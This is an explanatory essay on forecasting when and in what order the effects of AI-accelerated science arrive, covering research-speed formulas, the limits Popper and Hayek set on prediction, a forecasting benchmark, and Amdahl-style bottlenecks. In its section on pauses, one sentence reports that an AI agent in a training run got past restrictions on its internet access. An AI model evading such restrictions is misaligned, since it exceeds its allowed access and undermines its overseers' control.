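# Predicting when and in what order the effects of AI-accelerated science will arrive

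## What is being forecast when AI speeds up science?

AI-accelerated science is research in which artificial intelligence (AI) does enough of the work to change the rate of discovery and invention. Scientists already use AI to predict the shapes of proteins and to write code. Forecasters who write about acceleration are considering a larger change, in which AI systems pick the problem, design the experiment, interpret the result and plan the next one, and far outnumber human researchers. Medicines, materials, machines and weapons that would otherwise have taken several generations to arrive could then arrive within one. Governments and companies want to know when that will happen and what will come first.

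The term "transformative AI" refers to the size of the effect. Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, defined it in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), as software that changes the world as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Her yardstick was economic growth ten times faster than now, with the economy doubling every two and a half years instead of every twenty-five, or growing about 32 percent a year instead of just under 3.

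Science could speed up a great deal without meeting that standard. A way to prevent Alzheimer's disease would matter enormously but might add little to measured output. Output is also a weak guide to particular inventions. Epoch AI pointed out in *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) that even if output rose a hundredfold, nobody could infer from the figure whether anyone had built molecular nanotechnology, machinery that assembles things molecule by molecule. Cotra's definition also makes a poor starting point for timing the effects, because economists would recognise transformative AI only after the growth had begun. Forecasters therefore tend to count from something AI systems can do, such as the work of a human researcher.

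### One drug, from idea to use

A new medicine begins with an idea, such as a protein worth blocking and a molecule that might block it. Finding the idea is thinking work, the part of research made up of reasoning, calculation, design and writing, and it can take longer than any later step. Biologists had known about CRISPR, a part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to see that it could be a general tool for editing genes. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, cites this in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) as a discovery that scientists could have made years earlier.

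Researchers then have to test the molecule. According to Amodei, a former biologist, cell cultures can take days or weeks, animal studies take months, and studies in people often take years, or decades if they concern long-term health. These durations are waiting time, the part of research that takes as long as a physical, biological or institutional process takes, however good the thinking is. Researchers do more thinking work between these waits, when they analyse one trial and design the next.

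Regulators also add delays. They approved the mRNA vaccines against COVID-19 in nine months, which was very fast by their standards, but Amodei thinks about two months would have been defensible. In the United States, a key meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine took place almost a month after the companies announced the results of the final trial. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse give one possible reason in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025): the Food and Drug Administration must publish notice of such a meeting at least 15 days ahead, however good the vaccine is.

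Production involves both thinking and waiting. Engineers work out on paper how to make the drug in bulk, then builders put up the plant and technicians run test batches. Adoption comes last and depends on doctors, insurers and patients. Amodei notes that medicines do comparatively well at this stage because people generally use them once they exist, whereas regulation and misplaced fears have held back nuclear power and supersonic flight. A forecast of "a cure by 2035" could refer to the discovery of the molecule, the end of the trial or the pill's arrival in most pharmacies, which are years apart.

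A simple formula keeps thinking and waiting apart. Let C be the years of thinking work that a project needs at today's pace, W its years of waiting, and s the speed-up, the factor by which AI shortens the thinking. The project then takes

T = W + C/s

years. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a drug needs four years of thinking and six of waiting. Today it takes ten years. With a tenfold speed-up it takes 6.4, and with a thousandfold speed-up it takes six years and about a day and a half. The formula assumes that thinking and waiting take turns and that W stays put. Better reasoning might also remove some of the waits, for example if a simulation could stand in for an animal study. That would show up as a smaller W.

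### Four kinds of forecast

The calendar date that most people expect from a forecast usually stands for a spread of years. The scenario *AI 2027* has a date in its title, but in November 2025 its authors added a note to clarify that they did not know when anyone would build artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches skilled people at most mental work). When they published the scenario, 2027 was the single year they thought most likely, and their medians, the years by which they gave AGI an even chance, were somewhat later.

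A conditional forecast measures time from a stated event. In a paper for the research organisation Forethought, MacAskill and Moorhouse predict "a century in a decade", meaning that AI would drive a hundred years' worth of technological progress in ten years or less. The ten years begin soon after AI reaches parity with human researchers, the point at which AI systems can collectively do almost all the mental work of research. They consider this forecast more likely than not. By a century of progress, they mean what the world would achieve in a hundred years at roughly the pace of the last hundred. Their model of research and growth represents this as productivity rising 1.25 percent a year for a century, to about three and a half times its starting level. The forecast concerns the average across all fields, so they say it could come true with no progress at all in medicine.

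That starting point is easy to miss. The compiler of *2025 in AI predictions*, part of a yearly effort to collect and grade forecasts, entered the Forethought claim with the date 2035. A commenter asked where the date had come from, since the decade was supposed to start when the AI arrived. The compiler blamed two passages. In one, MacAskill and Moorhouse ask readers to imagine that all the discoveries of 1925 to 2025 had happened in the decade after 1925. In the other, they ask readers to imagine everything they would expect by 2125 happening within ten years. Because the paper dates from 2025, readers can easily assume that those ten years start then. MacAskill and Moorhouse rule out that reading in a footnote, where they add that a few years might separate parity from the start of the fast decade.

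The slip could make the date wrong by two decades or more. A century of progress in the ten years after parity could end in 2035 only if parity came in 2025. MacAskill and Moorhouse thought parity likely within two decades, so the ten years could end in the mid-2050s, or later with the lag. The compiler replaced the entry with another prediction from the same paper, that the largest training runs (the computations that produce new AI models) could grow roughly another 10,000-fold before they hit limits on electricity and other inputs, probably well within a decade. That decade is counted from the day of publication.

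Conditional forecasts are hard to test because nobody can show that one is wrong until its condition is met. People who disagree about whether AI has matched human researchers will also disagree about when the forecast period began.

An order forecast is a claim, without dates, that one effect will come before another. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect nanotechnology to come late in the burst of invention that follows parity. They also expect mathematics and computer science, which advance by reasoning and simulation, to speed up more than drug development or high-energy particle physics, which need slow or expensive experiments. This second expectation is about relative speed, so it gives an order only if we also know how much progress each field still has to make.

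A forecaster can estimate the earliest possible date for a result by adding up the time needed for steps that must happen in sequence and that nobody can shorten. Amodei lists a doubling of the human lifespan, to about 150 years, among the things that AI might achieve in biology within five to ten years, but he concedes in a footnote that people may not know within that time whether they have achieved it. Direct proof would require somebody to reach 150, which no one alive can do for another thirty years or so. This limit applies only to direct proof, because a reliable biological marker of ageing would let doctors judge a treatment much earlier. Amodei guesses that such markers may be what the field most needs.

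### The headline claims, and a dissent

Amodei's central prediction is that AI will compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10. He counts those 5 to 10 years from the arrival of what he calls powerful AI. By this he means a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, can work alone on tasks that take days or weeks, and runs in millions of copies at ten to a hundred times human speed. He reasons that a small number of discoveries, perhaps one a year, account for more than half of the progress in biology. Many of these are new tools, like CRISPR, and he thinks a much larger number of talented researchers could make such discoveries ten or more times as fast.

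He is also open to the idea of 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, but very sceptical of 100 years in one, even though 1,000 years in ten is the same average pace. The difference is that laboratories can run many projects at once, but each project needs several rounds of experiments, one after another, and a single year is too short for them.

Amodei converts his forecast into dates once, when he asks readers to imagine the results "7-12 years from now" on an aggressive timeline. He wrote in October 2024, so this means about 2031 to 2036 and assumes powerful AI by about 2026. If powerful AI arrived in 2031 instead, both dates would be five years later, but his prediction of 5 to 10 years from powerful AI to the results would not change.

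Cotra offers the boldest timing. Epoch AI quotes her as expecting that a vast population of superhuman AI agents would likely develop "truly sci-fi technologies like near-light-speed spacecraft or molecular nanotechnology" within a year or two of starting to invent. Epoch finds it quite plausible that AI would improve very fast once it had automated AI research, but says almost nobody has tried to work out, one technology at a time, whether enough such workers could then build these technologies within a couple of years. Cotra's timing need not contradict MacAskill and Moorhouse, who place nanotechnology late, because a late technology could still arrive in the second year if the burst of progress is short enough.

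Amodei's "5 to 10 years", MacAskill and Moorhouse's "a decade" and Cotra's "a year or two" aren't directly comparable because they start from different points. Amodei counts from a system with a particular list of abilities, MacAskill and Moorhouse from the point where AI's total research effort equals that of humans, and Cotra from a large population of agents that are already superhuman. People also disagree greatly about how much AI will accelerate science. In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Cotra agreed that this dispute drives much of the disagreement about everything else to do with AI.

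Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in 2025 that AI could even slow science down. Between 1900 and 2015, the yearly output of scientific papers grew 500-fold, while progress held steady or slowed by the measures they collected. In a survey by Patrick Collison and Michael Nielsen, for example, scientists compared Nobel-winning discoveries from the 1910s to the 1980s and judged the earlier ones about as important as the later ones, although funding and publication had grown vastly over that period. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that every such measure has flaws.

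They suspect that the growing number of papers is part of the cause. Scientists can read only so much, so as more papers appear, they focus on work that is already famous and overlook new ideas. Universities also reward researchers for the number of papers they publish, which pushes them towards safe topics. AI that makes papers easier to produce would then add to their number without speeding up progress. It would also spread mistakes. Misused machine learning had already led to errors in more than 600 papers across 30 fields before chatbots came into use.

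Both camps accept that research effort has grown much faster than results. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite an estimate that the effective number of researchers rose about twentyfold between 1930 and 2020 while technology advanced at a roughly constant rate. They infer that ideas get harder to find. If so, a large enough increase in effort can offset the difficulty. Narayanan and Kapoor think that harder ideas explain at most part of the slowdown, and they put more weight on how institutions filter and reward research. If they are right, extra output can do harm. In the formula, C/s shrinks while W grows, because results wait for human attention.

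Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is strongest for AI that helps human scientists write more papers, as the systems of 2025 did. It is weaker for AI that reads, checks and builds on results itself, which Amodei, Cotra, MacAskill and Moorhouse all assume. Even then, part of the argument still holds wherever people insist on understanding a result before they act on it. Narayanan and Kapoor do not regard a slowdown as inevitable. They want institutions to reform, and they see a use for AI in catching errors.

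With this much in dispute, a forecaster might do better to give up on dates and ask which effects will come first and how soon each could possibly come. Using the formula to predict a calendar date requires the year in which the AI arrives as well as W, C and s, and an error in any of them affects the date. Two effects of the same AI share its year of arrival, so a forecaster can compare them without knowing that year. A lower limit on the time from the AI's arrival to an effect requires only W, since T cannot fall below W however large s becomes. There is some precedent for leaving the year out. In 1903 Konstantin Tsiolkovsky calculated that liquid fuel could carry a rocket into space, 41 years before a rocket got there, and his calculation did not depend on when anyone would build one. Epoch AI, which tells this story, admits that it chose a successful example. If AI finds a way around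 waits that looked fixed, the lower limits fall and any ordering based on them no longer holds.

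## Why do dates become unreliable when AI does the research?

Most forecasts of when a technology will arrive treat a year as a fixed amount of research. A forecaster extends a trend line, counts how often similar discoveries were made in the past (the base rate), or asks engineers for a roadmap and adds up the years. None of these methods requires asking how much research effort is going into the problem. This omission did little harm for most of the last century because effort grew slowly. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, by Nicholas Bloom and three other economists, estimates that effort grew 4.3 percent a year between 1930 and 2015, a rate at which it doubles about every sixteen years.

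Moore's law, the best-known trend in technology, describes the steady growth in the number of transistors on a chip. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) estimate in *From AGI to ASI*, a report largely from Google DeepMind, that computing per dollar has grown about 1.5-fold a year for six decades. By Bloom's count, doubling the density of a chip in the 2010s took more than eighteen times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. The trend stayed steady because research effort grew as progress became harder, so there is no reason to expect the same rate if effort starts to grow ten times as fast.

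Base rates also assume a steady amount of research. If a field has produced one major advance per decade for fifty years, that rate reflects how much research was done each decade, and a tenfold increase in research could make it badly wrong within a year or two. An engineer who says a machine is fifteen years away is likewise assuming a certain budget and staff.

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that AI research effort already grows at least 25-fold a year. They multiply the yearly fall in the cost of running AI at a given level of performance, about tenfold, by the yearly growth in the computing power available to run it, about 2.5-fold. They measure research effort by how many human researchers it would take to contribute as much, and assume that research keeps a constant share of the computing power.

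Growth at that rate would give hardly any warning. Two years before parity with human researchers, the AI contribution would equal 0.16 percent of the human one, and a year later 4 percent. Total research effort would have grown about 8 percent between those two points, instead of the usual 4. It would double over the next year and grow thirteenfold in the year after parity. At fivefold growth, which is MacAskill and Moorhouse's cautious figure for the decade after parity, the warning would come somewhat sooner. AI would contribute 4 percent as much as humans two years before parity and 20 percent as much one year before.

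### What Popper, MacIntyre and Hayek rule out

Some philosophers think prediction faces a more basic problem than unreliable trend lines. In the 1957 preface to *The Poverty of Historicism*, Karl Popper claimed a logical proof that nobody can predict the course of history. He was arguing against the belief that history obeys laws that let a theorist predict its next stage. The essay *Can we predict the future course of history?* gives his two premises, which are that the growth of knowledge strongly influences human history and that no rational or scientific method can predict how scientific knowledge will grow.

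The argument depends mainly on its middle step, which Popper defended by arguing that no predictor, whether a scientist or a calculating machine, can use scientific methods to predict its own future results. A predictor that did so would already have the results, so they would no longer be in the future. He thought the same was true of whole societies of predictors, which means that replacing human researchers with AI would not get around the argument.

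In *After Virtue*, Alasdair MacIntyre illustrates the idea, which he credits to Popper, with a conversation in the Stone Age. One person predicts that somebody will invent the wheel within the next decade, and the other asks what a wheel is. To answer, the first has to describe a hub, spokes and a rim, and doing so invents the wheel, so the invention is no longer in the future. MacIntyre had discussed the theme earlier, in a 1972 lecture, *The Sources of Unpredictability in Human Affairs*.

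The example works because anyone who can describe a wheel has mostly invented it. But the Stone Age speaker could have predicted instead that within ten years one person would move a load that now takes four. That would have been a correct forecast about the wheel that didn't include its design. Forecasters make this kind of prediction whenever they say what a technology will do but not how. Someone can forecast a drug that halves deaths from pancreatic cancer without knowing the molecule. Moore's law held for decades, although nobody at the start could have designed the later chips.

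Popper's second premise is that nobody can predict how knowledge will grow, which would include how fast. He proves at most that nobody can know the content of a discovery in advance. The number of discoveries in a field, or the time it takes to double the performance of some device, isn't itself a discovery in that field, so his proof doesn't rule out predicting it. Popper also conceded in the same preface that his argument allows predictions that certain developments will follow under certain conditions. A conditional forecast such as "a century in a decade" is at least a type he allows.

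The argument does refute any claim to have a complete list. MacAskill and Moorhouse write that decision-makers in 1925 could not have foreseen precisely what a century of technology would bring, and their own list of dangers leaves room for technologies nobody has thought of yet. A forecaster who ranks the arrival of an HIV vaccine and a commercial fusion plant cannot include an invention nobody has conceived of, even though it might well come before both.

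Friedrich Hayek's Nobel lecture, *The Pretence of Knowledge* (1974), draws a more useful distinction for forecasting, between "pattern predictions", which concern the general features of what will happen, and predictions of individual events. Hayek argued that markets depend on more particular facts than any observer can gather, so an economist can state the conditions under which prices will balance supply and demand but can't say what the prices will be. He compared this to a ball game between players of about equal skill. To predict the result, an observer would need to know each player's attention and physical state from moment to moment, which nobody does.

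Hayek still thought mathematics was useful. He saw its great advantage in economics as the ability of equations to describe the shape of a pattern even when the numerical values are unknown. He objected to treating such equations as a way to calculate those values. He also warned that researchers come to treat a quantity as important because they can measure it. AI forecasters have unusually good figures for computing power, but much worse ones for the quality of the ideas AI produces.

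Hayek accepted that statistics can replace detailed knowledge where the parts of a system behave more or less independently, but not where the outcome depends on how the parts connect. Research looks like a mixture of the two. One laboratory's breakthrough can depend on a chance conversation, while the combined output of thousands of laboratories has followed fairly smooth curves. If research is such a mixture, the date of a particular discovery should be hard to forecast, and the average pace of a large field should be much easier.

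### Can AI systems forecast science?

*Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the AI systems that may one day do research can also predict where it is going. The researchers built a benchmark, CUSP, from 4,760 scientific results in eight fields that became public between January 2024 and March 2026. The natural science results came from the journals *Nature*, *Science* and *Cell*, and the AI results came from widely read papers and the leaderboards of standard tests. The researchers searched several databases for the earliest public trace of each journal paper, so that a preprint could not reveal the answer.

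They turned these results into 17,429 questions. Some test whether a model can predict if a stated advance will happen by a certain date, and include altered versions that did not come true. Others require the model to choose which of four technical approaches will succeed, predict the month and year of an advance, or propose its own solution. They tested six models: GPT-5.4, GPT-4o and GPT-OSS-20B from OpenAI, Claude Sonnet 4.5, LLaMA 3.3 and DeepSeek R1. The main scores cover only results that appeared after a model's knowledge cutoff, the date at which its training data end.

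The models did well at choosing the approach. GPT-5.4 picked the right one 79 percent of the time, against 25 percent for guessing. No model did much better than chance at predicting whether an advance would happen at all. The scores in the main table run from 45.3 to 52.6 percent, though the text gives 43.5 as the lowest. Wu and colleagues say that answering "no" every time would have scored 57 percent. That comparison is probably unfair to the models, because the researchers corrected the models' scores for any leaning towards yes or no, and the same correction should lower the score for a constant "no" to about 50 percent.

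One question was about compounds that act on the opioid receptor in an unusual way. The researchers asked GPT-5.4 whether anyone would show by December 2025 that such a compound strengthens the pain relief of morphine and fentanyl in mice without worsening the side effects on breathing and the heart. GPT-5.4 answered no, citing the low base rate of such specific findings. When asked for a date, it predicted November 2029, but the result came out in December 2025.

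All six models tended to predict dates that were too late. The median error ranged from four months for LLaMA 3.3 to 26 months for GPT-4o, and was six and a half months for GPT-5.4. The test's design must explain part of this. Every result in the test had already appeared by March 2026, and projects that took longer than expected were not included. A forecaster who sensibly spread the probability over ten years would look late on nearly every question.

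Wu and colleagues also report that always guessing the average date of all the results after a model's cutoff beat every model by a wide margin. On a scale where 1 means the exact month, this guess scored 0.857 on GPT-5.4's questions, while GPT-5.4 scored 0.270. But nobody could have known that average beforehand, and GPT-5.4's questions span only about seven months, so a guess near the middle could be off by only a few months.

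A question about the future gives better evidence of a real bias. In April 2026 the best AI agent scored 79.6 percent on OSWorld-Verified, a test of operating a computer, and Wu and colleagues asked the models when a system would reach 83 percent. Claude Opus 4.8 did so in May, earlier than any of the models had predicted. This is a single case, which the researchers chose as an illustration.

Not knowing the literature explains little of the failure on dates. When the researchers let GPT-5.4 search the web for material from before its cutoff, its date score rose by 0.07. Searching without that limit, which let it find the answers, added another 0.44. People did better with the same evidence. On 100 AI results, human participants correctly judged whether an advance would happen 73 percent of the time, compared with 52.5 percent for GPT-4o. Their date score was also higher, at 0.65 against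 0.54. The participants answered after the events, so some may have half-remembered an outcome, although they were told to skip anything they recognised. GPT-4o was also far from the strongest of the six models at choosing the approach.

CUSP's results fit Hayek's distinction fairly well. The models could often identify which method was plausible, but this was little help in predicting whether a particular team would succeed or when. Wu and colleagues leave open whether the same weakness extends to whole fields and long-term trends. Their results also come from a period when people still did most of the research, so individual dates were already hard to predict before any great acceleration.

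### An equation for the pace of research

A forecast of average pace needs some link between effort and progress. Economists use a research production function, an equation that gives the rate of technological progress from research effort and from what people already know. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse use this version:

growth rate of A = α × S^λ × A^(−β)

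A is the level of technology, measured here by productivity, S is research effort, and α is a constant that matches the equation to today's pace. The other two symbols stand for two kinds of diminishing returns.

The exponent λ (lambda) represents "stepping on toes". Researchers who work at the same time duplicate one another's work, so doubling their number less than doubles the pace. MacAskill and Moorhouse follow Bloom and his co-authors in setting λ at 0.75, so a hundred times the effort gives about thirty times the speed. The exponent β (beta) represents "fishing out", which happens because researchers find the easy ideas first. With β at 2.4, once technology has doubled, the same effort makes it grow less than a fifth as fast as before.

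If research effort grows steadily, technology eventually grows at λ/β times the rate of effort. With λ = 0.75 and β = 2.4, effort growing at 4 percent a year gives technology growth of 1.25 percent a year, the pace MacAskill and Moorhouse use to define an ordinary century of progress. They conclude that fitting a century of progress into a decade requires research effort to grow at around 100 percent a year, or 600-fold or more over the ten years.

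Those two figures don't quite match, since doubling every year for ten years multiplies effort by 1,024. In their footnotes, MacAskill and Moorhouse get the 600 by assuming that effort jumps 21.5-fold at the outset, which is enough to make progress ten times faster when λ is 0.75. Effort then has to grow 40 percent a year, ten times the normal rate, to hold that pace as ideas get harder to find. Over ten years, that growth multiplies effort by another 29, for a total of about 620. A real research effort would build up gradually, so more of the work would come late and the total increase would have to be larger. They report solving this case numerically and finding that effort would have to grow about 100 percent a year.

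Solving the equation directly gives a slightly less favourable answer. If effort doubles every year from today's level, the decade produces about 81 years of ordinary progress. If the decade starts at parity, when AI contributes as much as all human researchers together, total effort starts at twice today's level and the decade produces about 97 years of progress. So the claim is approximately right if that initial doubling is included.

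MacAskill and Moorhouse's conservative case assumes that power shortages have stopped the growth of training runs by the time AI reaches parity, and that AI doesn't speed up its own improvement. Algorithms still get 2.5 times more efficient each year and the computing available to run them doubles, so research effort grows fivefold a year, or about ten million-fold (10^7) in a decade. They calculate that this would bring over 300 years of progress. The direct solution gives about 280, or just under 300 with the initial doubling. Returns diminish severely on either estimate, since ten thousand times as much effort as in the doubling case yields only about three times the progress.

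They allow for laboratories, equipment and slow trials by raising the required growth from about 1,000-fold to 10,000-fold. The conservative projection in the table, 10^7-fold, is still a thousand times larger than this. At one point the text gives that projection as ten billion-fold, which would make it a million times larger. A multiplier on thinking is a rough way to represent waiting time, since waits can set a minimum length for a project that no amount of extra thinking can shorten.

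The greater doubt is whether the equation's form still holds so far outside the data. Its exponents come from the decades when the number of researchers grew twentyfold, but the model applies them to a ten million-fold increase in effort. In a footnote, MacAskill and Moorhouse try an alternative, which they credit to the economist Phil Trammell, where the pace of progress depends on the logarithm of effort. This might be the case if a growing workforce ran out of tasks that people can do in parallel. Even without any fishing out, a ten million-fold increase then makes progress only about thirteen times as fast. They acknowledge that their case is no longer clear under this version, especially once fishing out is included.

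The pace also reaches thirteen times normal only at the end of the decade. If effort climbs fivefold each year from today's level, the average over the ten years is about seven times the normal pace, which gives seventy years of progress instead of a hundred. However, MacAskill and Moorhouse cite work by Ekerdt and Wu suggesting that about half of the apparent stepping on toes comes from a fall in average talent as more people enter research. Copies of an AI system would not get less talented as their number grew, so λ might be nearer to 1 and progress faster than in the main model. Nobody has data on a research workforce of that size to show which value of λ is right.

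### Fast growth and the date of a single technology

The growth of effort also affects how wrong a forecaster can be about one technology. Suppose that an invention needs R years of research at today's level of effort, and that effort grows g-fold each year. After T years the accumulated research comes to (g^T − 1)/ln g, where ln is the natural logarithm. Setting this equal to R gives

T = ln(1 + R ln g) / ln g.

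R corresponds to C, the thinking work in T = W + C/s, but the speed-up now keeps rising. The formula leaves out the waiting time W and the stepping-on-toes effect. The table gives T in years.

| Research needed, at today's effort | Effort grows 4% a year (g = 1.04) | 50% a year (g = 1.5) | Doubles yearly (g = 2) | Fivefold yearly (g = 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R = 10 | 8.4 | 4.0 | 3.0 | 1.8 |
| R = 100 | 41 | 9.2 | 6.1 | 3.2 |
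| R = 1,000 | 94 | 14.8 | 9.4 | 4.6 |

People are usually very unsure how hard an unbuilt technology is. An engineer might only be able to say that it needs between 10 and 1,000 years of research at today's effort. If effort grows at 4 percent a year, that estimate is almost useless for predicting the date, since the technology could arrive in 8 years or 94. If effort doubles every year, the range is 3.0 to 9.4 years. Fast growth shrinks the error that comes from misjudging difficulty, because a project ten times as hard takes only a few more doublings of effort.

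A forecaster who knew when the acceleration would start, and roughly how fast effort would then grow, could therefore date the thinking work behind many technologies more closely than anyone can today. So AI doesn't always make numerical forecasts impossible. Allowing for "stepping on toes", where researchers working in parallel duplicate each other's work, makes little difference. With λ at 0.75, the middle entry for yearly doubling rises from 6.1 years to 7.6.

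But the forecaster doesn't know either of those things. For R = 100, the answer falls from 9.2 years to 3.2 as g rises from 1.5 to 5, a range of rates that informed people might defend. Any error in the starting date shifts the predicted arrival by the same amount. If, for illustration, the acceleration begins between 2028 and 2045 and effort then doubles every year, a technology with R between 10 and 1,000 would arrive between 2031 and about 2054. Uncertainty about the starting date accounts for 17 of those 23 years.

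Genewein and colleagues write that under exponential growth or anything faster, "uncertainty margins rapidly explode", and that a median forecast may be of little use for decisions. This is compatible with the previous point because the two answer different questions. Over ten years, research effort grows 58-fold at g = 1.5 and about ten million-fold at g = 5, but the dates when the work for one particular invention will be complete differ by six years between the same two growth rates. "How long after the start will this arrive?" is therefore a much better question for a forecaster than "What will science have achieved by 2040?"

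### What the historical record leaves out

So far g has been a constant, but it may not stay one. AI systems that improve AI software would produce better AI researchers, which could improve the software again without new hardware. MacAskill and Moorhouse call this a software feedback loop. They point out that most inventions speed up research only once. The Xerox 914 photocopier of 1959 saved researchers trips to the library, including those at Xerox who designed its successors, but this did not lead to explosive progress in photocopiers.

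Whether AI differs depends on how much software performance improves when the research input doubles. If performance at least doubles too, over many doublings, each round of improvement comes at least as quickly as the one before. If it improves by less than that, the rounds get slower and the burst fades. Suppose the first doubling of performance takes one year. If each later doubling takes 70 percent as long as the previous one, ten doublings take a little over three years. If each takes 130 percent as long, they take almost 43. Forecasters would see the same first year in both cases.

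MacAskill and Moorhouse cite estimates from several kinds of software in which doubling the research effort more than doubled efficiency, and they put the chance of an accelerating loop at roughly even. The software estimates are only indirect evidence for such a loop, because people supplied the research effort, so better software did not enlarge the workforce that was writing it. The loop makes a large difference to g. In their scenarios for the decade after 2025, AI research effort grows at least twelvefold a year without the loop and at least fiftyfold with it. They also think the loop could run for a long time before reaching a limit, since by one rough measure language models need 100,000 times as much computation as a human brain to learn.

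Genewein and colleagues describe the same possibilities as curves. In exponential growth, the growth rate stays constant. In hyperbolic growth, it rises with the quantity itself, which in theory becomes infinite at a definite date. Real systems run into frictions well before then, so the curve bends into an S. Genewein and colleagues write that the automation of AI research has only just begun and nobody knows where those frictions will set in. An S-curve can look just like explosive growth early on. They recommend tracking the share of AI research done by machines, which might at least show which curve the field is on before the difference becomes obvious.

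We also can't tell from the record what people will decide. MacAskill and Moorhouse's forecast applies only if the world keeps scaling up AI "without collectively agreeing to slow down". In 2026 two leading companies slowed parts of their own work without any such agreement. In August OpenAI announced that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. According to its later account, *Path to Astra*, it also delayed its largest planned training run until August 28. In an August 31 post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic wrote that it had suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks. In late September the Press Trust of India reported a broader halt at OpenAI, covering all other training, testing and tool use by its most capable models, after an agent in a training run got past restrictions on its internet access.

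The effect of a pause is easy to calculate once its length is known. For example, the technology with R = 100 and effort that doubles every year arrives about ten and a half months late if effort stops growing for one year after year three but research continues at the level it has reached. If research stops altogether for a year, the technology arrives a year late. Pauses of a few weeks at one or two companies would barely change a forecast that covers decades, but a long halt across the industry would move every date in it.

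The probability of such a halt is much harder to estimate, partly because forecasts influence it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, lists the effect of forecasts on what they predict as one of the limits of current methods. Believing that a century of progress will happen within ten years gives one government a reason to slow AI down and a rival a reason to hurry. OpenAI gave no end date for its September pause. The Associated Press reported that the company would resume training once it was confident that additional safeguards were in place.

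## How far can one slow step limit the whole?

The arrival times calculated so far include only thinking work. A drug that AI designs in an afternoon still has to be tested in animals and people. How much this waiting slows the whole project depends on what share of the project it takes up and whether researchers can rearrange their work around it.

For a single project, the answer follows from T = W + C/s. The project takes W + C years today and W + C/s years with AI, so it runs

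(W + C) / (W + C/s)

times as fast as before. As s grows, C/s shrinks towards zero and the ratio approaches (W + C)/W, which it can never exceed. Gene Amdahl made the same argument in 1967 about computers that divide a calculation among many processors. Amdahl's law is the rule that speeding up part of a process can never save more than the time that part took.

If a project needs six years of thinking and four of waiting, a tenfold speed-up of the thinking cuts the total from ten years to 4.6, and a hundredfold speed-up cuts it to 4.06. However fast the thinking gets, the project still takes at least four years, so it can't run more than 2.5 times as fast as today. The first tenfold improvement saves more than five years, and the next saves about six and a half months. After that, even infinitely fast thinking would save only about three more weeks, so any large further saving would have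 to come from shortening the wait.

The limit depends heavily on W. If the same ten-year project contained two years of waiting, it could run up to five times as fast, and with one year of waiting, up to ten times. Only calendar time counts. Speeding up a task that runs alongside something slower does not make the project finish sooner, even if that task takes up most of a laboratory's staff and money.

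### Where does a tenfold limit come from?

Amodei's forecast of 50 to 100 years of biology in 5 to 10 amounts to a tenfold speed-up. In *The Novelty Bottleneck*, Liang (2026) derives the same figure from Amdahl's law, assuming that roughly 90 percent of scientific labour is routine and the other 10 percent consists of insights that must come one after another. If AI makes the routine part almost instantaneous, the overall speed-up is limited to 1/0.10, or tenfold.

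Liang offers the 90 percent as a hypothetical and gives no source for it. Most of the evidence he collects comes from programming. In one trial, run by the evaluation group METR, 16 experienced developers took 19 percent longer on their own projects when they could use the AI tools of early 2025. Such evidence doesn't show how a biologist's working year divides into routine and insight. The limit also depends heavily on the share of work that is routine. The speedup can be at most fivefold if that share is 80 percent, 20-fold if it is 95 percent, and 100-fold if it is 99 percent. The match with Amodei's figure is therefore weak support for either figure, since any other share would have given a different limit.

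The slow tenth of the work in Liang's model is insight, which belongs to C in the formula, not waiting time. He counts running assays and screening compounds as routine work that AI can speed up, and he treats clinical trials and other physical tests as an extra delay outside the model. He argues that more copies of an AI system can't speed up a chain of ideas in which each depends on the one before. That seems right, but faster thinking can speed it up, and Liang accepts that a system thinking a hundred times as fast as a person could get through a year of successive insights in a few days. He also expects the novel share of the work to shrink as AI systems gain experience, which would raise the limit.

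### Many experiments at once

Amdahl's law applies to one project with a fixed set of steps. Liang mentions Gustafson's law as a counterpoint from computing. Under Gustafson's law, people with more processors can take on more work in the same time instead of finishing the old work sooner, and laboratories can also expand their work in this way.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a trial takes four years and one drug in ten succeeds. A company that tests one drug at a time will need ten trials on average, or 40 years, to find one that works. If it tests 20 at once, and they succeed or fail independently, it has an 88 percent chance of at least one success after four years. Every trial still takes four years, but the likely wait for a drug that works falls from decades to the length of one trial. AI could supply the 20 candidates, but somebody would still have to pay for the trials and find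 the patients.

Amodei doubted that a century of progress could happen in one year because research takes successive rounds of experiments. Running trials side by side doesn't shorten that sequence. Three successive rounds of four-year trials take twelve years, however many trials each round contains.

### Trading experiments for thinking

Researchers can also replace some experiments with thought, as when a chemist calculates more and synthesises less. Economists describe such trades with an equation that combines two inputs:

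Y = (aK^r + (1 − a)L^r)^(1/r)

Here Y is the pace of progress, K is experimental capacity, L is the amount of thinking, and a is the weight on experiments, between 0 and 1. Y, K and L all equal 1 today. The exponent r describes how well one input can replace the other. Economists usually express this as the elasticity of substitution, 1/(1 − r), which is higher when replacement is easier.

If r is negative, L^r shrinks towards zero as L grows. With K fixed at 1, the pace then approaches a ceiling of a^(1/r). The table shows what happens if experiments and thinking have equal weight (a = 0.5).

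| r | Elasticity of substitution | Pace with 1,000 times the thinking | Pace with unlimited thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.50 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 10.4 | 32 |
| 0 | 1 | 31.6 | no limit |

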